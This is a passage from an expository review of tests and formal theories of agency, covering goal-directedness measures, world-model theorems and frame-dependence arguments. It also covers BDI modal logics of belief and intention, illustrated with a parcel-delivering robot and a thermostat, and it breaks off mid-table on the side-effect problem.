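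If nobody knows a system's goal, an algorithm can search a range of possible goals for the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure with the true goal and with this search in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach the far corner without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. In their first test, they made the agent's policy worse by adding more random moves. With a random-move setting of 0.1, the agent scored 2.4 for the true goal and 26.1 for the best goal the search found. At 0.9, both scores were below 0.1.

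They then kept the policy optimal and made the task easier by enlarging the target:

| Squares in the target | Score for the true goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true goal mostly falls, because many policies can reach a large target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. The score for the best goal stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicts its behaviour better. In the first row, the goal found by the search scored lower than the true goal, which can happen because the search may miss the best goal.

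A system can also score well on this measure by accident. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that goes right out of habit scores 0.69, the same as one that looks for the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which the system was observed, and that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they lead to different situations. They suggest deliberately changing the environment and then applying the measure, which would combine it with the causal test. That seems the best way forward, because the score would measure how well a goal predicts the system's behavior, and changing the environment would test whether it is the right goal.

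The results also depend on which variables the investigator chooses. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little, because any fixed policy can look perfectly directed at producing its own outputs.

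### What a capable agent must have learned

None of these tests requires looking inside the system. But Richens and Everitt proved that a system that does well enough under enough changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, a model of what causes what and with what probabilities.

One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment by making random decisions and seeing who recovers. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The proof combines changes to the environment in different proportions and finds the points at which the best decision switches. An investigator can work out the probabilities and the causal connections from those points. If the agent's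 decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the model an investigator can recover is slightly less accurate.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must do well under a very large set of changes, covering every relevant variable in the environment, and the best decision must depend on the environment. The result also fails in some rare, finely balanced environments. Most importantly, the agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine how well it does. A doctor making a diagnosis meets this condition, but the mouse on ice does not, because its choice affects its position. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to such cases.

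Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a different theorem for agents whose actions do change their environment. They kept the environment the same and varied the goal. Their agent can pursue sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an investigator can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

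√[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

Suppose the mouse on the icy floor will try to go right 100 times, returning to the middle after each attempt. Before it starts, it must bet on whether it will end up on the right more than *r* times. If the ice lets it go where it chose with probability 0.75, a good agent will bet yes when *r* is below about 75 and no when *r* is higher. The investigator can therefore work out how slippery the ice is by offering the mouse bets with different values of *r* and seeing where its answer changes. For *P* = 0.75 and *δ* = 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.065 when *n* is 101 and about 0.020 when *n* is 1,001.

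The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully and get from any state to any other, that the probabilities stay the same, and that the agent doesn't choose at random. The proof doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. To choose well, a mouse with one move to make needs to know which direction is better, but not by how much. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even a partial model of the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

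They also tested the method on an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions, but they still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agent learned to handle longer sequences of goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that agents can observe only in part. Choosing partly at random therefore does not let an agent avoid learning about its environment, although for such agents the proof requires *δ* to be below ½ and the estimates improve more slowly. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

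These theorems make it harder to argue that a very capable agent might only be following simple reflexes. But they do not provide a test for agency, because a weather-forecasting program can contain an excellent model of the world without acting on it. They also do not show that an agent has beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Even Block's giant table of responses would satisfy the theorem if the responses were good enough. An investigator could then recover a model of the world from the table, although the machine only looks up the next entry.

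## Is agency in the system or in the observer's description?

Most tests for agency, including the causal test and Orseau and colleagues' comparison of explanations, require the investigator to decide something first. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that better tests would not remove this requirement, because investigators can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices that the system itself does not determine.

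They start from the three biological conditions, but treat having a goal and adapting one's behaviour to it as separate conditions. Each of the resulting four conditions needs a choice:

- a boundary between the system and its environment;
- a set of variables for working out whether the system is the source of what it does;
- a standard for what counts as really pursuing a goal;
- a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

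On the source of action, Abel and colleagues quote Kenton and colleagues' remark that finding an agent in a causal model is "relative to a frame", meaning a choice of variables. By the causal test, for instance, a model of a thermostat and a room contains no agent, but a model that also includes the designers does. But the smaller model leaves something out. To show that the choice of variables is arbitrary, Abel and colleagues need two equally good models that give different results. They claim such cases exist but do not work one out.

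The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A system with a fixed rule, such as a frozen language model, is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule does. These verdicts don't conflict, since people only have to decide which kind of change they mean by "adaptive".

### What changes when the boundary moves

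Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. It seems natural to include the stick in the agent if the person is using it to feel their way in the dark, but not if they are just carrying it home.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows mathematically what the choice of boundary between an agent and its environment can affect. A program that learns to play video games often shrinks each picture of the screen before processing it. An engineer can treat this step as part of the program or as part of its environment. Many learning programs run in exactly the same way under either description, but some of the quantities researchers use to describe them change.

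One of Jiang's examples is easier to follow with a coin. Suppose a player's early moves set the chance, *p*, that a coin will land heads, up to a maximum of 0.9. After the coin lands, the player bets on heads or tails and wins a point if right. The full-size picture shows the coin, but shrinking the picture blurs it out.

- If the shrinking is part of the player, the player receives a picture that shows the coin. The best policy is to read the coin and bet accordingly. This wins every time, so the early moves don't matter.
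- If the shrinking is part of the environment, the player receives only the blurred picture. The best policy is to raise *p* to 0.9 and bet on heads.

A player who raises *p* to 0.9 and bets on heads averages 0.9 points. This is the best possible average with the second boundary, but 0.1 below the best with the first. Any test of agency that compares a system with the best it could have done will have the same problem, because the best possible result depends on the boundary. In the extreme case, we can treat every random number the game will use as part of the world's starting state. The best policy then requires knowing the outcome of every chance event in advance, which no real player does.

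Jiang lists the best policy and the best achievable score among the quantities that depend on the boundary. The average score of a fixed policy from fixed starting conditions does not, and anyone can estimate it by running the program many times. (Abel and colleagues cite a numbered proposition of Jiang's for this, but that proposition is about whether data can confirm a certain assumption.)

This is a real result, but it is weak evidence that agency depends on the observer. A person with a stick weighs more than the person alone, but that doesn't make weight depend on the observer, because we have weighed two different things. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument also rests on the other three choices. I think the choice of a goal standard is its strongest part.

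### Three readings of one thermostat

Abel and colleagues point out that we could describe a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle to dismiss such goals, and it is hard to find one in the behaviour itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem for people in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour, well or badly. An observer sees only the behaviour.

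The same description applies to a device that holds a room at 20 degrees by turning the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. At least three readings fit:

| Reading | Reward for switching as it does | Reward for switching the other way | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 | 0 | Chooses the action with the highest reward |
| Perfectly incompetent | −1 | 0 | Chooses the action with the lowest reward |
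| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows the same rule whatever the reward is |

Watching the device for longer will not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the system would do in every situation. Turning the dial to 22 helps only if we assume that the dial sets the reward. On the indifferent reading, the dial is just another input to the rule. The causal test has a similar limit. It can show that a mouse adapts to the location of the cheese, but a mouse that was trying to avoid the cheese and always chose the worst way to do it would adapt in the same way.

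We often explain people's behaviour by their mistakes, so reading an agent as incompetent is less perverse than it sounds. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. We call this a bias, but their behaviour also fits a desire to pay more when one's number is high.

Choosing the simplest reading does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a reading's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We can turn a program for the sensible reading of someone's behaviour into one for an indifferent reading by adding a short instruction to work out what the person does, do that, and set every reward to zero. The simplest indifferent reading is therefore at most slightly more complex than the sensible one. Reversing both the sign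 of every reward and the planner's response to rewards also adds very little to the program, so the sensible reading and its exact opposite are about equally simple. These results hold in any programming language that can express such additions briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible reading is much more complex than the indifferent one, so preferring simplicity would mislead us. They do not prove this, but argue for it partly on the grounds that human biases are complicated and people disagree about what is rational. But human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest way to generate it might use the person's actual desires. In that case the indifferent reading would be slightly longer than the sensible one. The opposite reading would still be about as simple as the sensible one.

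People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. Even with such assumptions, it can be hard to say exactly what the goal is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of a mouse that might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. An experimenter can rule out some of these goals by offering other food, but can always describe the remaining goal in more detail.

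### Who observes the observer?

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an account of agency cannot leave it to observers to draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. If a system is a distinct agent only because an observer separates it from its surroundings, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs a second observer to do the same for it, and so on without end. They conclude that an agent must be able to distinguish itself from its surroundings. Jonas made a related point when he wrote that the identity of a living thing, unlike that of an artefact, is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

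This is a good argument against the claim that observers create agents, but Abel and colleagues claim that any measurement of agency needs a frame, and a frame is not an observer. The Moon moved relative to the Earth before anyone existed to choose the Earth as a reference point. Likewise, a person who chooses a frame can be an agent relative to some other frame even if no one chose that other frame, so there is no regress.

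The argument is a bigger problem for *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), which holds that a system's norms and beliefs "belong to the observer as much as to the agent itself". If only agents can attribute goals, Virgo and colleagues have to explain how the first attribution happened. Two people could each treat the other as an agent, but this circle would explain the first attribution no better than the endless series does.

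Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that at least one agent does not depend on an observer, not that bacteria are such agents or that self-maintenance makes them so. Someone could accept the argument and still hold that only conscious beings define themselves.

### Relative does not mean arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary, but a quantity can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. If a passenger walks forward in a train moving at 30 metres per second, their speed might be 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Anyone can measure both speeds and convert one into the other. Some quantities, such as the passenger's acceleration while the train's velocity is constant, are the same in both frames.

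*Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) argues that a theory without a fixed observer needs rules for comparing different observers' accounts. Such rules make it clear which parts of the theory are convention. Abel and colleagues don't have them yet. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave to future work a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof that agency depends on one. Jiang's result supplies a small part of what they need by separating a few quantities that change with the boundary from one that doesn't.

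Virgo and colleagues formalise another part, in which an observer chooses which system to treat as the agent, what goal to attribute to it, and how to interpret it as pursuing that goal. Suppose that a room warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. A thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and leaves it unchanged at 20. If the observer counts staying between 19 and 21 degrees as success, the thermostat can succeed for ever. The observer can then say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees while the heating is on, and at 20 or 21 while it is off.

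If the observer counts temperatures from 18 to 22 as success, and allows every starting point that keeps the room in that range, the heating thermostat believes only that the room is somewhere from 18 to 21. Its beliefs therefore depend on the observer's choices, but the observer cannot attribute any belief they like. For example, the heating thermostat cannot be certain that the room is at exactly 20, because it also heats when it has just sensed 19. Beliefs must change in a way that fits what the system does and senses, and whether they do is a fact about the system and the assumed environment.

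Virgo and colleagues proved that a system can keep things within the chosen range if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply success. This applies even to a doorstop, which can be interpreted as having a single belief that never changes. The theorem covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) develops a related framework for systems that behave partly at random. Neither result proves Abel and colleagues' claim. The theorem could not show that the observer's choices are unavoidable, because its definitions take those choices as given.

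*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) illustrates why someone has to choose which part of an interaction to call the agent. It measures how much a system's inputs affect it (plasticity) and how much the system can affect its future inputs (empowerment), and suggests that a system is an agent if both are above zero. It also proves that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa, so whenever the agent passes the test, its environment does too. The test detects two-way influence, and we need another reason to call a mouse the agent rather than the maze it is in.

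Other recent papers include the frame in the result. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to stated choices, including time horizons, and compares systems only when those choices match. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats the boundary, the scale and the time horizon as part of an experiment's design. This seems like the right practice, and physicists do the same when they say what a speed is relative to.

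### Do organisms single out a frame?

Virgo and colleagues suggest ways to remove the observer from the account of agency. One is to study every possible boundary and goal together. Another is to treat self-maintenance as more fundamental than other goals, so that success means continuing to exist. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* defends a version of this second idea, arguing that we can identify a living system's norms from its organisation "in a non-arbitrary way". An observer can group half a bacterium with the water next to it, but this would not explain how the bacterium's processes keep one another going. A bacterium that never finds food will also eventually die, whatever boundary or goal an observer chooses.

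This rules out many frames but leaves more than one. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* notes that an amoeba's outer membrane is a stable constraint on one timescale and a process of constant repair on another. *Ecosystem health and malfunctions* applies the same approach to ecosystems. If ecosystems also maintain themselves, a bacterium in a pond belongs to two self-maintaining systems, and what is good for the pond may kill the bacterium.

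We also still have to choose which goal to attribute to a system. The philosopher John Searle argued that biological functions exist only because people value life and survival. In *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, Weber disagrees, arguing that a claim about a function relates a part, its activity, a type of system and a goal state. "The function of the heart is to pump blood" is incomplete until we specify a goal state such as survival, but then it is true or false whatever we value. Similarly, swimming upriver is bad for a Pacific salmon's survival, since it dies after spawning, but good for its reproduction. Biologists can establish both facts without establishing which goal is the salmon's own. Defenders of the biological view can reply that a salmon must survive for a while to pursue any goal. That makes survival a precondition of its other goals, but it doesn't make survival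 the goal that all its behaviour serves.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that an outside observer's interpretation of a system may vary with how much agency the observer assumes, and looks for a mechanism inside the system that initiates its actions. Finding one would help explain where the actions come from, but we would still have to decide which system to look inside.

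### Can predictive success choose the frame?

Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a rule for choosing the frames that best predict or explain what a system does. This rule would reject the description of a rock as wanting to convince people it is a rock. It also often works well for deciding where a system's boundary lies. For example, someone predicting a coding agent's next edit will do better by considering the whole loop than the model alone.

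*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) instead proposes choosing the boundary and internal description that together maximise its measures of intelligence and consciousness. This rule could give a definite answer, but it favours whichever description makes the system look most intelligent and conscious. The choice of measures also becomes part of the frame.

The three readings of the thermostat predict exactly the same behaviour, so we cannot choose between them by testing their predictions. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know when the heating will come on, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to help a person, who needs to know whether that person is getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a helper who assumes nothing about the person's planner cannot rule out doing very badly. However the helper acts, there is some possible reward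 function under which the result would fall short of the best by at least half as much as the worst possible choice could.

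## How does formal logic represent beliefs, goals and intentions?

An observer who starts from behaviour has to guess what a system wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann found. Logicians instead stipulate what an agent believes and wants, then work out how it must behave if it is rational. To do this, they need exact meanings for "the agent believes that" and "the agent intends that", which most of them define using possible worlds.

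### Belief and possible worlds

A *possible world* is one complete way things could be. Suppose a robot arrives at room 12 with a parcel. The door may be locked or unlocked, and the recipient may be in or out, so there are four possible worlds. The robot's microphone then picks up the recipient's voice through the door, which rules out the two worlds in which she is out. She is in the room in both remaining worlds, so the robot believes that she is in. The door is locked in only one of them, so the robot has no belief about whether it is locked.

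In general, an agent believes a statement if the statement is true in every world compatible with the agent's beliefs. This sounds circular, but logicians take the set of compatible worlds as given and use it to define belief. Let B(w) be the set of worlds that the robot considers possible when the actual world is w. Then:

- Bel φ is true in w if and only if φ is true in every world in B(w).

*Modal logic* is the study of operators like Bel. Whether "not φ" is true in a world depends only on whether φ is true in that world, but whether Bel φ is true depends on whether φ is true in other worlds. The actual world doesn't have to be in B(w), so the robot can have false beliefs, for example if the voice came from a radio.

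With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then", the standard axioms of belief are:

- *Consistency*: Bel φ → ¬Bel ¬φ. If the robot believes that the recipient is in, it does not also believe that she isn't.
- *Positive introspection*: Bel φ → Bel Bel φ. If it believes that she is in, it believes that it believes this.
- *Negative introspection*: ¬Bel φ → Bel ¬Bel φ. If it does not believe that the door is locked, it believes that it does not believe this.

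Each axiom corresponds to a condition on the worlds. Consistency holds if B(w) always contains at least one world. If B(w) were empty, every statement would trivially be true in all its members, and the robot would believe everything. Both kinds of introspection hold if B(v) equals B(w) for every world v in B(w).

These axioms describe an idealised believer. Negative introspection requires a robot with no information about cats to believe that it has no belief about whether a cat is behind the door. The definition of Bel also makes the robot believe everything that follows from its beliefs, because those consequences are true in all the same worlds.

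### Building intention out of belief and preference

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, used possible worlds to turn much of Bratman's account of intention into formulas. They wanted principles that could serve as specifications for artificial agents and approximate a theory of human action. They defined intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action, rather than giving it a basic operator. The formulas below follow Meyer and colleagues' slightly simplified version.

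In this logic, each world is a whole history with a single future. F φ means that φ is true now or at some later time, and G φ means that it is true from now on. φ U ψ means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true, or forever if ψ never does.

At nine o'clock, the robot considers three histories possible:

| History | What happens | Does the robot prefer it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The door is unlocked, and the robot puts the parcel in the room at 9.05 | Yes |
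| 2 | The door is locked, and the robot fetches a key and puts the parcel in the room at 9.20 | Yes |
| 3 | The door is locked, nobody can find a key, and the parcel goes back to the depot | No |

**Preference.** An agent selects its preferred worlds from those it believes possible. Pref φ is true if φ is true in all the preferred worlds. Let *d* be the statement that the parcel is in room 12. F *d* is true in histories 1 and 2, the robot's preferred worlds, so it prefers that the parcel get there. It doesn't believe that the parcel will get there, because F *d* is false in history 3, which it also believes possible.

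Every preferred world is also a believed one, so the robot "prefers" whatever it believes (Bel φ → Pref φ). If it believes that the corridor is cold, it also "prefers" that the corridor is cold. Pref therefore covers everything that holds in all the futures the robot has settled on, including what it cannot change, and has little to do with liking. The robot can still prefer that the corridor will be warmer later.

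An agent has an **achievement goal** φ when it prefers that φ will be true at some point and believes that φ is not true now: AGoal φ = Pref F φ ∧ Bel ¬φ. For example, the robot prefers that the parcel will be in the room and believes that it isn't there yet.

A **persistent goal** is defined as PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ (AGoal φ U (Bel φ ∨ Bel G ¬φ)). The robot keeps this achievement goal until it believes that the parcel is in the room or never will be.

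**Intention.** Intend φ = PGoal φ ∧ Bel F ∃a Happ(a, φ), where Happ(a, φ) means that the robot performs action a and φ is true afterwards. The robot intends φ if it has φ as a persistent goal and believes that an action of its own will achieve it.

Meyer and colleagues read the last clause as a belief that the agent *can* achieve the goal, but the formula requires the robot to believe that it *will*, because each history has only one future. While history 3 is still possible, the robot can have a persistent goal of delivering the parcel, but it does not intend to deliver it. If the receptionist confirms that there is a spare key, the robot can rule out history 3 and can then have the intention.

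The original definitions, as set out in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005), instead require a belief at the moment of action. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that it was about to do it. If someone bumps into the robot and the parcel slides through the door, the parcel has arrived, but the robot has not carried out an intention to push it in. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) requires slightly more, namely that the agent believe throughout the action that it is doing it.

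These requirements exclude some accidents, but they don't explain the difference between what an agent does and what happens to it. The logic assigns an agent to each event, so anyone applying it to Davidson's climber first has to decide whether the loosening of his hands is something he does.

### When may the robot give up?

The definition of a persistent goal allows the robot to stop once it believes that the parcel is in room 12, even if it has left the parcel in room 13. It may also stop if it believes that the parcel will never get there, for example because a fire has destroyed it. A locked door is not a sufficient reason to stop if there is a key at reception.

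The simplified definition also makes the robot carry on if the recipient cancels her order. Cohen and Levesque's full definition avoids this by adding another condition under which the agent may drop the goal. Meyer and colleagues illustrate this condition with a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb the dormitory wall. When another student opens the door, the first student abandons the plan, although he has neither climbed the wall nor found it impossible to climb.

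Levesque and colleagues write this condition as a reason *q* for having the goal, and let the agent drop the goal if it comes to believe that *q* is false. If *q* is that the recipient wants the parcel, the robot can stop when she cancels. They call an agent without such a condition "fanatically" committed. But the definition doesn't limit what *q* can be, so *q* could be that nothing more interesting has turned up, in which case the robot is hardly committed.

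Another problem arises if the robot loses track of the parcel. Suppose it pushes the parcel through a flap and cannot tell where it landed. It no longer believes that the parcel is outside the room, so by the simplified definition it has no achievement goal, although it ought to check. Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin proposed a different definition of an achievement goal:

- AGoal φ = Pref F Bel φ ∧ ¬Bel φ

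Under this definition, the robot wants to reach a state in which it *believes* that the parcel is in the room, and it keeps the goal while it is unsure. This definition seems better because an agent can stop for the right reason only if it can find out that it has succeeded.

### Singh's objections

The computer scientist Munindar Singh published the best-known criticisms of the theory in 1992. He had also criticized its definition of commitment in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, arguing that a theory of commitment must relate commitment to the rationality of limited agents.

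One of the 1992 objections, which Creel reports, concerns a theorem that Cohen and Levesque called "From persistence to eventualities". For the robot, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. The robot has a persistent goal of getting the parcel into the room.
2. No agent keeps such a goal for ever, so the robot will drop it at some point. (Cohen and Levesque assume this about all agents.)
3. Before it drops the goal, it must believe either that the parcel is in the room or that it never will be.
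4. By assumption, it doesn't come to believe that the parcel will never be there, so it comes to believe that the parcel is there.
5. By assumption, the robot's beliefs about this are always true, so the parcel gets there.

None of these steps requires the robot to do anything. Singh imagined having a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. If Singh never came to believe this impossible and was always right about where Kohl was, the theorem would imply that Kohl would end up on the summit, even if neither of them had tried to get him there.

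The proof is valid, so the fault must lie in the assumptions. The second step is suspect because a person can keep a hopeless wish until they die. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, add an assumption that rules out endless procrastination. If an agent has a persistent goal and does not come to believe it impossible before dropping it, the agent will at some point intend to achieve it and have a plan that it believes will work. With this assumption, Singh's wish about Kohl is a commitment only if he eventually makes a plan.

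Singh also showed that an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Suppose the robot has just rung the bell on purpose. It now believes that it has just done so, but an agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is not yet true. The robot therefore cannot intend to ring the bell again straight away.

Creel and colleagues reply that agents intend an action together with an outcome. Someone who rings an alarm a second time wants to warn the people within earshot now, and a lumberjack wants each stroke to make a deeper cut. They conclude that agents should not intend actions for their own sake. That seems too strong, since a person might hum the same note twice simply because they like humming it. Their account could cover this case if "I have now hummed it twice" counted as an outcome, but then it would no longer support their conclusion.

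The remaining objection concerns agents with several tasks. If the robot also has to empty a bin and hasn't decided how to combine the two jobs, it does not know its full sequence of actions in advance. Under the original definition of intending an action, it then cannot carry out the intention, even if the parcel arrives and the bin ends up empty. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, a commitment to bring something about oneself, from a strong one, which adds a belief that a particular plan will now succeed. The robot can have both weak intentions at nine o'clock and work out the order later. This account is closer to Bratman's partial plans than the original definition was.

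Other researchers have questioned how much the agent must do itself. David Sadek and Philippe Bretier pointed out that an agent may achieve a goal by prompting someone else to act, as when the robot hands the parcel to a receptionist who takes it upstairs. They also discussed a stronger definition, under which an agent commits to using every means it believes would work. Critics replied that this definition might commit someone who intends to visit Paris to stealing a car if the trains are on strike.

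### Worlds as branching trees

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a primitive, which means it is not defined in terms of belief and goals. Each of the three has its own set of possible worlds. "BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention, but the logic uses goals, which are mutually consistent desires that the agent has chosen.

Rao and Georgeff also made each world a tree with one past and many possible futures. The branches within a world represent the agent's choices, and the differences between worlds represent what it doesn't know. If the robot can turn left or right at a junction, one world contains both branches. If it doesn't know whether the door is locked, it considers at least two worlds possible, one where the door is locked and one where it isn't. A statement about the future is *optional* if it is true on at least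 one branch from the present moment, and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them. The robot can therefore believe that it is able to deliver the parcel, written Bel(optional F *d*), without believing that it will.

An attempt can also fail. In Rao and Georgeff's example, a thief who robs a bank brings about different consequences from one who tries and fails, and both differ from one who never tries. Under one of their axioms, an agent who intends to do a basic action next will do it, where "do" includes trying and failing. Meyer and colleagues find this strict, because an agent may reasonably want to postpone what it intends. But the axiom applies only to an intention to act at the very next moment, so the robot can still intend now to ring the bell at noon.

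To connect the three attitudes, Rao and Georgeff use *sub-worlds*. A sub-world is what remains of a tree after someone prunes some of its branches and leaves everything else as it was. Each belief world must have a sub-world among the goal worlds, and each goal world must have one among the intention worlds. Suppose that, in one belief world, the robot can do any of three things:

| What the robot can do | In the belief world | In the goal world | In the intention world |
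|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the parcel to the recipient in her room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the parcel on her desk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Take the parcel back to the depot | Yes | No | No |

Pruning can remove options but never add any. So if something is an option in every goal world, it is also an option in every belief world, and the same holds between intentions and goals:

- Goal(optional F *d*) → Bel(optional F *d*)
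- Intend(optional F *d*) → Goal(optional F *d*)

The robot cannot have a goal that it believes is out of reach. The first formula requires Rao and Georgeff's agent to believe that it has the options its goals require. Cohen and Levesque's Bel φ → Pref φ looks like the reverse, but it means that their agent has to include in its preferred futures whatever it believes will happen.

### Three robots and a locked door

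Cohen and Levesque make persistence part of what an intention is. Rao and Georgeff leave it out of the meaning of Intend and add it as a separate axiom, so they can describe agents that are more or less stubborn. Let I be short for Intend(inevitable F *d*), the intention that the parcel will get to the room whichever branch events follow. Their three *commitment strategies* are then:

- *Blind*: I → inevitable (I U Bel *d*). The robot keeps the intention until it believes that the parcel is in the room.
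- *Single-minded*: I → inevitable (I U (Bel *d* ∨ ¬Bel(optional F *d*))). It also stops if it no longer believes that delivery is possible.
- *Open-minded*: I → inevitable (I U (Bel *d* ∨ ¬Goal(optional F *d*))). It also stops if delivery is no longer one of its goals.

The three robots find the door locked:

| Situation | Blind robot | Single-minded robot | Open-minded robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception has a key | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention while delivery is still a goal |
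| Reception has a key, but the recipient no longer wants the parcel | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention | Drops the intention if it drops the goal |
| Nobody will ever be able to open the door | Keeps the intention | Drops it on learning this | Drops it on learning this |

The open-minded robot gives up in the last case because it cannot have a goal that it believes is unreachable.

Under the sub-world rules, an agent that intends to deliver the parcel must also have delivery as a goal, and must therefore believe that delivery is possible. This means a blind robot can't accept that the door will never open and keep trying anyway, because it has to go on believing that it can deliver the parcel. Similarly, the single-minded robot has to keep delivery as a goal for as long as it believes that delivery is possible. The strategies therefore restrict what the robots may believe and want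 as well as what they intend.

Rao and Georgeff also assume that agents eventually give up every intention, whether or not they have achieved it. A blindly committed robot can do this only by coming to believe that the parcel is in the room. If its beliefs are always true, the parcel must get there, so in this model the door cannot stay shut forever. This resembles Singh's example of Kohl on Everest. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge the weakness, noting that the result is the same whether or not the agent acts intentionally.

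They therefore proved a more useful theorem about a single-minded agent that does only what it intends. If the agent also keeps its beliefs about success after each step, it will come to believe that it has succeeded, and if its beliefs are true, it will have succeeded. They think it reasonable to expect an agent to keep these beliefs "in a world free of surprises", which rules out surprises such as a locked door.

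The branching trees also help with a puzzle that Drew McDermott published in 1982. A rescuer intends to save a girl called Little Nell and is confident that the plan will work, so the rescuer concludes that she will be safe, sees nothing left to do, and drops the intention. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, believing that she is safe on at least one branch is no reason to stop, because she may not be safe on others.

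### Intending the filling without the pain

A patient who believes that fillings always hurt can intend to have a tooth filled without intending the pain, but a logic that represents intentions with possible worlds can easily get this wrong. If she has her tooth filled in every world she aims for, and it hurts in all of them, the logic seems to imply that she intends the pain too. Philosophers and logicians call this the *side-effect problem*.

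In Cohen and Levesque's system, a patient who chooses to have a filling and believes it will hurt also prefers, in their sense, that she will be in pain, because all her preferred worlds are worlds she believes possible. Cohen and Levesque accept this but deny that she must intend the pain, because an intention has to persist. If she learned that the dentist had a good anaesthetic, she would stop preferring the pain, although she would not believe that she had already felt it or that she would never be in pain again. The pain is therefore not a persistent goal, and she does not intend it.

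Rao and Georgeff object that this depends on her changing her mind. Suppose that she isn't in pain now, goes on believing that fillings hurt, and keeps the appointment. Her preference for the pain then lasts until she feels it. She also believes that she will have her tooth filled and that this will leave her in pain, so she intends the pain by the simplified definition.

The objection does not cover every case. If the dentist retires before the appointment and she can't find another, she gives up the filling and the pain together without believing that she will never be in pain, so the pain was never a persistent goal. This fits Creel's summary of the theory, in which an agent can have a persistent goal without having one for a consequence it always believes in. But then whether she intends the pain this morning may depend on whether the dentist retires this afternoon, which is hard to accept.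 The problem comes from defining an intention partly by what the agent will later do.

Rao and Georgeff's solution works however firmly she holds the belief. The sub-world rule requires each belief world to have a matching goal world, but it allows other goal worlds as well:

| World | Does she have the filling? | Does it hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal world pruned from what she believes possible | Yes | Yes |
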